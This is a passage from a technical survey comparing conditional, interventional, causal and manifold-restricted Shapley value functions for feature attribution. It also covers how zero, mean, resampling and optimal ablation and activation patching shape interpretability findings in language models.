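$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

For conditional Shapley values, one averages the model's output over all the data points that match $x$ on the features in $S$. For interventional Shapley values, which many papers call marginal, one takes every data point, overwrites its features in $S$ with the values from $x$, and averages the model's output over the resulting inputs. The missing features then keep their usual relations to one another but lose their relation to the features in $S$.

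The two value functions are equal when the features are independent, but features almost never are. SHAP, a widely used software package, drew attention to the difference. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created it, defined the value function as conditional in 2017. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming independence, which gives interventional values. Aas and colleagues considered this an error and set out to correct it. Others replied that the error was in the original definition and that interventional values were the right ones to compute.

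### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose a data set has two features that are always equal, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ then give the same output for every data point. The table shows how each value function explains their output of 1 at (1, 1). The empty group of features always has a value of 0, and the full group always has a value of 1.

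| | $f = x_1$ | $f = x_2$ | $f = (x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Conditional $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. To compute the interventional value of the group containing only the second feature, we set $x_2$ to 1 and draw $x_1$ from the data, where it averages 0. The group's value is therefore 0, and the second feature gets no credit whether it is added before or after the first. To compute the conditional value, we use only data points where $x_2$ is 1. In all of them $x_1$ is also 1, so the group's value is 1. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and each is added first half the time, so each gets half the credit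 on average.

The three models have different interventional values but the same conditional values. Every model of the form $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ gives the same outputs on real data, and its interventional values are $w$ and $1-w$. Someone who has seen only those outputs therefore cannot rule out values of 100 and −99, just as with identical regressors.

Suppose a third feature is added that always equals the other two and that none of the models uses. Its interventional value is 0, and the other interventional values don't change. Under the conditional value function, each of the three features gets 1/3 because they all carry the same information. Adding the unused copy therefore lowers the conditional values of the other two, even though the models are the same.

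With conditional Shapley values, adding a copy of one feature can even change the credit given to another feature that it does not resemble. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive general formulas for this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. We can apply them to a small case. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the model output their product. When both are 1, the output is 3/4 above its average, and each feature gets 3/8. If we add $C$, a copy of $B$, the conditional value of $A$ rises to 5/12, while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues note that this could affect a fairness audit. If $B$ is a protected characteristic and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that perfectly tracks it, two auditors who disagree about whether to include $C$ will report different numbers for the same model.

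### The argument for interventional values

The main objection to conditional values is that they give credit to features a model does not use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example as above, with the model $x_1$ and a second feature that always equals the first. They trace the problem to a confusion between observing and intervening. If we observe that $x_2$ is 1, we learn that $x_1$ is also 1, but if we set $x_2$ to 1 ourselves, we learn nothing about $x_1$ and the output does not change. Judea Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X_2 = 1)$.

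Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real characteristics of a person from the numbers that someone types into a model. Income and education may affect each other in the world, but the number in the income field does not affect the number in the education field. Both fields affect only the output. When we intervene on some fields, the others therefore keep their usual distribution, which gives

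$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the characteristics affect each other in the world, because the question is only about the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the objection with a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The model used three of the features and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero, but all seven still received nonzero conditional Shapley values. An auditor who had required a model to ignore a feature might wrongly conclude from such values that the model used it.

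They found a second problem when they computed conditional averages directly from the data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, every non-empty group of features matches only that patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so all ten features end up with equal shares whatever the model does. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the result depends on how similar they have to be. The conditional value itself is defined by the true distribution. The fault is in estimating it from 442 rows, which is still a serious obstacle in practice.

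Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the causal objection further. For a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2)$$

If the model ignores the first feature, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the feature still gets a conditional Shapley value of $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that the same values come from averaging over two causal models, one in which $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation in both directions, and that nobody should use them when features are correlated.

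This is decisive if an attribution is supposed to be a causal claim about the model. Supporters of conditional values can answer that their attributions are not causal claims. Learning a patient's weight tells us something about what a model that reads only body mass index will predict, and this is true without any causal assumption.

Numerical tests have not settled the choice, because each side has used its own definition as the standard. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and found that the interventional values came closer than the conditional ones to $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. For a linear model this expression is the interventional value, so the result was guaranteed apart from estimation error. Aas and colleagues report that their method comes closer to the "true" Shapley values, which they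 had defined as conditional.

### The argument for conditional values

Aas and colleagues start from the idea that $v(S)$ should estimate the model's output as closely as possible from the features in $S$ alone. Under squared error, the best estimate is the model's average output conditional on those features. For example, if we know only that an applicant is a retired judge, we should average over incomes typical of retired judges, not students.

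Critics object that interventional values depend on inputs that could not exist. Rozenfeld, who defends interventional values, gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Splicing one person's age with another's licence status will produce twelve-year-olds with licences. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is defined as the product of the first two, so almost every splice breaks a rule that holds for all the real data. The model was never trained on such inputs, and its outputs for them may have little to do with how it treats real ones.

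Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often each method gives a wrong explanation in a case where they knew the right answer. (The data manifold is the region of feature space where real data lie.) They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, all features were noisy copies of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were copies of the opposite value, which made the point an outlier. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations had a much lower error rate.

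This happened because splicing normal points together creates outliers. The detector correctly flagged these inputs even when the group contained none of the five features that made the original point an outlier, which left less for those features to explain. The error came from comparing the outlier with artificial points instead of normal ones.

More worryingly, interventional values can conceal what a model does. Suppose a model uses a person's sex, and the other features determine sex exactly. Replacing the sex input with a formula based on those features gives a new model that makes the same decision about every real person, but the interventional value of sex falls to zero. Frye and colleagues tried an approximate version of this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex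 field. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its interventional value for sex, averaged over the data set, was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

An adversary can exploit SHAP's use of spliced inputs to test a model. Kumar and colleagues recount that Slack and colleagues built models in 2020 that discriminate against real people but show no bias on the spliced inputs.

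Both sides therefore appeal to fairness, but they are asking different questions. In the census experiment, the interventional value of zero correctly showed that changing the sex field alone no longer affected the output. It would have been a mistake to infer that the network treated men and women alike. A positive conditional value shows that the output carries information about sex, but not that the model has reconstructed someone's sex from other features. The model might use only working hours, which differ between the sexes, and the conditional value would still be positive.

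Frye and colleagues embrace this reading, describing conditional values as measuring dependence on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's place in a formula. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is exactly the probability of the outcome given the features in $S$. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features, by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 groups of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional value in a single fixed model. This supports using conditional values to describe which features are useful for prediction. It also gives reason to doubt that they describe a particular model, since any other model that predicted the true probabilities would get the same values.

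### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the task. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes that paper's two main cases. A loan applicant who wants to know which entries would improve the chance of approval needs interventional values, which are "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes involved in a blood cancer needs conditional values, which are "true to the data", because the biologist is using the model only to find relationships in nature.

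Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) keep this division in their survey of 24 algorithms, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. They recommend interventional values for learning a model's functional form, for example when debugging it, and conditional values for learning which information the model depends on. In one of their examples, a model predicts mortality without using body mass index. The index still gets high conditional credit because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

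Michiels and colleagues agree that the two kinds of Shapley value suit different tasks, but they object to describing conditional values as true to the data rather than to the model. Conditional values depend on both, so they are true to both. Their example is a model that outputs $x_1$, used in two settings. In a court, $x_1$ records whether a convict has offended before and $x_2$ is race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. The explanation should arguably give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack. The hospital argument works only if obesity raises the heart rate and is not merely correlated with it, and Michiels and colleagues concede that causal knowledge would be better where it exists.

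They propose to report both explanations by splitting each conditional value in two. When feature $i$ joins a group $S$, the value changes by

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]}_{\text{interventional part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S]}_{\text{dependence part}}$$

where $X_R$ stands for the features still missing. The first part is the effect of setting feature $i$ while the missing features stay as they were. The second is the effect of revising our expectations about the missing features now that we know feature $i$.

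In the model $x_1$ with two identical features, both features get a conditional value of 1/2. The first feature's half is entirely interventional, and the second feature's half comes entirely from dependence. In the model $x_2$ this is reversed, and in the average of the two models each feature gets a quarter from each part. The split therefore distinguishes the three models, which conditional values alone cannot do. But computing it requires running the model on splices, which brings back the problem of impossible inputs. The data determine only the sum of the two parts.

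### Causal and manifold-restricted values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with Janzing and colleagues about using interventions but think they intervened on the wrong thing. Both papers write the value function as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but in *Causal Shapley Values*, $do$ changes the characteristic in the world rather than the number in the input field, so anything the characteristic causes also changes.

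In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The temperature is 13 °C on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. Interventional Shapley values give the same explanation for both predictions. Causal Shapley values give some credit to the season because it affects the temperature, so they reflect that 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

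Causal Shapley values require a causal graph, which is a diagram of which features affect which. Heskes and colleagues compare four graphs that produce exactly the same distribution of two features: the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, both have a common cause, or each affects the other. Interventional and ordinary conditional values are the same for all four graphs, but causal values can differ. In the running example with the model $x_1$, the causal values are 1 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, because changing $x_2$ would not change $x_1$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 1/2 and 1/2. No amount of data of the same kind would decide between these answers, and neither would complete access to the model, because neither shows which causal graph is correct. Chen, Covert and colleagues regard the need for a graph as the main drawback of causal values, because researchers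 seldom know the graph.

Another proposal keeps the interventions but discards the impossible inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, choose a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where real data are reasonably common and define

$$v_{\mathcal{Z}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\big]$$

In practice, the method is to make splices as before and average the model's output only over those inside $\mathcal{Z}$. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $\mathcal{Z}$, their value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, so tampering with a model only outside $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot change its explanations.

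Taufiq and colleagues tested this on a model that outputs $x_1$, with a second feature, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.85. Interventional values ranked $x_1$ first for all 500 test points. Manifold-restricted values wrongly ranked $x_2$ first for 4 per cent of the points, and conditional values did so for more than 30 per cent. The researchers then altered the model outside a region that contained 99.9 per cent of the data. After this change, interventional values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points, and manifold-restricted values did so for about 10 per cent.

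The method thus gives up some accuracy about the original model to protect against manipulation, and the size of $\mathcal{Z}$ determines how much. A larger region brings the values closer to interventional ones. This compromise is unavailable when two features are always equal. If $\mathcal{Z}$ excludes every point where they differ, setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves only splices in which $x_1$ is also 1, so the manifold-restricted values are 1/2 and 1/2 for all three models, the same as the conditional values. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes the points where they differ, the values are the interventional ones.

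### The stability theorem

The example of the three models might seem contrived, since real features are rarely identical. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a general result that also covers features that are merely similar. They ask whether two models that behave almost alike on the data must have almost the same attributions. They measure the distance between two models by the typical size of the difference between their outputs on real data:

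$$\|f - g\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big]}$$

For conditional Shapley values the answer is yes. If $\phi(f)$ is the list of a model's conditional values at a random data point, then

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_i \big(\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)\big)^2\Big]} \;\le\; \|f - g\|$$

Two models whose outputs typically differ by 0.01 have conditional Shapley values that typically differ by no more than 0.01, taking all features together. If the models give the same outputs on all the data, their conditional values are identical.

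Interventional values can fail in two ways. The first can occur when splicing produces inputs in a region with no real data. Two models can then agree on all the data but differ on the spliced inputs. In the running example, the model $x_1 - x_2$ and a model that always outputs zero agree on every data point. But at (1, 1), the interventional values are 1 and −1 for the first model and 0 and 0 for the second. Miroshnikov and colleagues call interventional values ill-posed in this situation because they are not a function of the model's outputs on the data.

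The second failure can happen even when every spliced input is possible. Roughly speaking, it happens whenever splicing can produce some combinations of two features arbitrarily many times more often than they occur in reality. The network's behaviour on the data then determines the interventional values, but a tiny change in that behaviour can change them by any amount.

In one of the paper's examples, the interventional values are far larger than the model's outputs. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same random quantity, with a standard deviation of 1, plus separate measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model $10(x_1 - x_2)$ multiplies the difference between the errors by 10, so its outputs on real data are typically about 0.14. Its interventional values are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, which are typically about 10 in size and nearly cancel. If the errors shrink and the multiplier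 grows at a suitable rate, the outputs approach zero while the attributions grow without limit.

With exact copies, the interventional values are not identified, because the outputs on real data do not constrain them at all. They are weakly identified with near copies, since the outputs determine them in principle, but a small error in the outputs can produce a much larger error in the values. Miroshnikov and colleagues worry about companies that retrain their models regularly. Two versions of a model may perform equally well and make nearly the same decisions, yet lead the company to give customers quite different reasons for those decisions.

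The change in interventional values is not an error, because the models really do differ on inputs that the data do not cover. The same paper proves that if two models also behave similarly on the splices, their interventional values are similar too. The drawback of conditional values' stability is that they cannot reveal such a difference. If the two features began to differ in future, so would the outputs of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, and conditional values computed from past data would not have shown that this could happen.

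The theorem is about exact conditional values, which are hard to compute. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ groups of features, so 30 features require about a billion conditional averages. Many of these have almost no matching data. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in the data set will have. The usual remedy is to train a second model to estimate the averages, but it is difficult to check the accuracy of those estimates. Two teams could therefore report different conditional values for the same model and data, though the difference would shrink as their estimates improved.

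### Which evidence identifies which value

A conditional value depends only on the distribution of the features and the model's outputs on inputs from that distribution. By Basse and Bojinov's result, anyone who knows both can identify it, so an outside auditor can do so from a sufficiently long record of applications and decisions. An interventional value also depends on the model's outputs for splices, which the record does not contain. Someone who can submit invented applications can obtain these outputs. The table compares the four value functions for the model $x_1$ when the two features are identical.

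| Value function | Required besides the feature distribution and the outputs on real data | Credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Nothing | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Interventional | Outputs on splices | 1, 0 |
| Causal | A causal graph and, in general, outputs on splices | 1, 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$; 1/2, 1/2 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ |
| Manifold-restricted | A chosen region and the outputs on splices inside it | 1/2, 1/2 if the region excludes unequal features |

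Conditional values require less evidence than interventional values, but that does not make them better, because they answer a different question. An auditor who has only the record cannot use conditional values to find out whether the model reads $x_1$ or $x_2$, however precisely they are computed, because the record is compatible with both.

Computing Shapley values requires data even when the model's weights are known. Both value functions average over a distribution of features, which the weights do not determine. The same feature in the same model can therefore receive different Shapley values in two cities with different populations. Interventional values depend on the typical levels of the missing features, and conditional values also depend on the correlations between features.

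### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Rozenfeld (2024) tried to settle the controversy in favour of interventional values, but the paper did not produce a consensus. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works, most of them published before 2025, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods, but they do not pick one as best. In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because this amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to state the value function, and they include this in a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions.

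Other researchers still hope to improve the value function. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes a variant that takes the causal context of the features into account, continuing work that Heskes and colleagues began. The proof about conventions in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) is closer to the survey's view.

Sarpong and Commey are right that a request for "the" contribution of a feature has no single answer when features are dependent. But some disagreements can still be settled. Whether changing one field alone would change the output is a fact about the model, and conditional values can get it wrong. Suppose a bank reports that an applicant's sex received a credit of −0.2. If the value is interventional, the model must use that field, but a conditional value can be nonzero even when the field is not an input to the model.

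## Choosing how an internal component is removed

To ablate an attention head, a researcher has to replace its output with some other value, which raises the same problem as filling in a missing input feature. The problem is harder inside the network because researchers can't spot an implausible list of activations by looking at it, as they could spot a twelve-year-old with a driving licence. Later components also receive the replacement and may react to it, so the researcher has to decide whether to let them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) warns that replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs may lead to different circuits for the same model and task.

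### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common kinds of ablation by what replaces $A(x)$.

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything the component adds, including any part that is the same for every input |
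| Mean ablation | The average of $A$ over many inputs | How far the component departs from its average on this input |
| Resampling ablation | $A(x')$ for a randomly drawn input $x'$ | The effect of having this input's value and not another's |
| Patching from a chosen prompt | $A(x^*)$ for a prompt $x^*$ that differs from $x$ in a known way | The effect of that difference, so far as it passes through the component |
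| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage on average | How much worse the network must do without the component's information |

Patching from a chosen prompt is the most specific removal method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that respond to the language. The method misses components that act the same on both prompts. Comparing prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, for example, misses a component that only makes the answer a country.

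Any of these replacements can put the network into a state it never reaches in use. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and some never take values near it. An average can be just as unnatural. Mueller cites Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which no input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues preferred replacing activations with values from other inputs for this reason.

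Values from other inputs are each realistic alone, but their combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce such a point unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of altering activations in language models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

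### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do damage. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They want to measure only the effect of the deletion.

Setting a component to 0 can have a different effect from resampling it. Suppose A and B both copy X, which is 1 half the time, and the network outputs A OR B. If we set A to 0, B still supplies the right output for every input. If we resample A, the output is wrong a quarter of the time, because A is sometimes 1 when X is 0. Both replacements remove all of A's information about X, so the errors under resampling come entirely from these false 1s.

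Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

where $M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between them. In the example, $a^*$ is 0. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

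Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP modules of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They replaced each component's output with a value that they initialised at the average and adjusted by gradient descent, a method called optimal ablation. For the median component, this did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as using the average. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. The ranking of components from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from patching in activations from prompts with other names, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

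Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation gives the unique answer to how well the network could have done without a component. They are correct, but the method is not right for every question. In the OR network, it gives A and B zero importance each, because the network can do without either one. It also compensates for the loss of a constant contribution, whereas another researcher might want to count that contribution.

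### Twelve neurons that seemed to know capital cities

A component's constant contribution can easily be mistaken for knowledge. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons from two layers, using measurements and estimates of how much setting each neuron to zero reduced the margin. All interventions acted only at the last token of the prompt.

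Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the neurons' effects were additive. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets kept nearly the same order of importance. Zeroing the original 12 neurons also cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. Many researchers would have taken these results as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

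Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1 per cent or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the activations with their averages over other questions also had almost no effect.

The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron removes a signal of about 2.5, but swapping in its value from another question changes the signal by only about 0.1. The same neuron was also the strongest on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options, which would be odd if it held a fact about France.

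The random-neuron control could not reveal this. It rules out the possibility that zeroing any 12 neurons would do the same damage. But zeroing neurons that supply a large constant signal will do more damage than zeroing random ones, just as zeroing neurons that store a fact will. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them even favours those with large constant signals. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher has to test the same neurons with a replacement value other than zero.

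The results under zeroing and resampling are compatible because the answer depends on a signal from these neurons that hardly differs between these questions. The signal might differ on other kinds of text, which Yavuz did not test. Resampling does not always make a component look less important than zeroing does. In the OR network, A looks important under resampling but not under zeroing. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two steps of reasoning, substituting values from other questions did substantial damage.

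### Noising and denoising

A researcher can patch between two prompts in either direction. Noising starts from a clean prompt, which the network answers correctly, and overwrites a component with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the answer becomes wrong, the network needed the clean value. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores a component to its clean value. If the right answer returns, the clean value was enough to restore it.

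Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to show why these two experiments are not symmetric. The table shows the results of both experiments on an AND gate and on the two OR networks. X is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Run | A AND B, both copy X | A OR B, both copy X | A OR B, B silent unless A is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
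| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, B corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate because the output requires both, but denoising finds neither because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. When both nodes of the OR gate copy X, noising finds neither node and denoising finds both.

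Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too, but this does not quite work for a silent backup. B is 0 in the clean run, so restoring its clean value does nothing, and denoising finds only A. Because denoising restores a value recorded from the intact run, it can distinguish the two OR networks, which forcing the nodes to fixed values could not do.

Researchers could find the silent B by forcing it to 1 in the corrupted run, which turns the output on. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components in this way, as well as ablating active ones. The injection shows that B can turn the output on, but not that it does so in normal use, where B is always 0.

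*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* combines noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Connections that both find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, in which contributions add up. The researchers tested this sorting on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For supposed OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as expected if those components are interchangeable. However, the sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

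Denoising can also make a mechanism look shorter than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of the earlier steps and is enough to restore the answer.

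### Letting later components react

Later components respond to the replacement in a total effect and keep their intact values in a direct effect. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the output when A has the value $a$ and B has the value $b$, and let $B(a)$ be the value B takes when A is $a$. If an ablation changes A from $a$ to $a'$, the total and direct effects are

$$\text{TE} = Y(a, B(a)) - Y(a', B(a')), \qquad \text{DE} = Y(a, B(a)) - Y(a', B(a))$$

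The direct effect minus the total effect is $Y(a', B(a')) - Y(a', B(a))$, the amount of output that B's reaction restores. The table gives these quantities for the two OR networks when X is 1 and the ablation sets A to 0.

| | Both nodes copy X | B silent unless A is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact value of B | 1 | 0 |
| Output without A, B free to react | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect of removing A | 0 | 0 |
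| Output without A, B held at its intact value | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect of removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Output restored by B's reaction | 0 | 1 |

Holding B fixed, as in Halpern's remedy, thus separates preemption from overdetermination.

A direct effect of zero does not establish overdetermination by itself, because A might do nothing. The researcher also has to show that removing B alone leaves the output unchanged and that removing both nodes changes it. These results rule out a network that relies only on B and one that relies on neither node.

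*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines both terms relative to a theory of causation and argues that Halpern and Pearl's theory distinguishes them oddly in at least one example. Because the label depends on the theory, it is safer to report what happened with B fixed and with B free than to report only "preemption".

McGrath and colleagues measure the direct effect of a transformer layer without rerunning the network. They use the network's final step to convert the layer's output directly into logits. That step includes normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and they hold this divisor at its value from the intact run. Removing a head changes the size of the stream, and therefore the divisor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling alone could offset around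 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. "Everything else held fixed" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says whether it includes the divisor.

Holding every later component fixed can also hide a component's indirect effect. Suppose a head finds the repeated name and passes this information to a later head, which outputs the other name. The first head's direct effect on the logits is close to zero, although the answer depends on it. To test whether such a head has a backup, a researcher can remove the head, hold only the suspected backup at its value from the intact network, and let the other components respond. If the output falls much further than it does when the backup can also respond, the backup was compensating for the removed head.

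This test creates an artificial state. When B is a silent backup, the network never has X = 1 with A and B both at 0 unless someone intervenes. B has to stay silent during the test because the claim is about which node supplied the output while B was silent. The same state would be poor evidence for predicting what happens when A fails in use, because B would then react.

### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

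Artificial states caused a sharper dispute over patching only part of a component's activation. A network may represent a feature as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation along such a direction. Distributed alignment search uses training to find a direction along which this replacement changes the model's answer in the intended way.

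Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find directions that the network does not normally use. In their example, the three hidden units for an input $x$ are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$. It would respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0, so $h_3$ alone determines the output.

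Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5 along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This replaces the sum of the two units and preserves their difference. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays 1, so $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$. The patch carries over variation in $h_1$, which the output ignores, and changes the output through $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

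Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry the order of the two names in indirect object identification, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. Patching along the direction removed 47 per cent of the logit difference, whereas patching the MLP's entire activation raised it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell from 47 to 13.5 per cent. The same test reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 141 to 128 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

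In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They think the patch reveals something about how the network represents information, and they object that the test for illusions would also reject $h_3$, the one unit that carries the signal. They calculate that removing the ignored part of the $h_3$ direction leaves only 20 per cent of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8.

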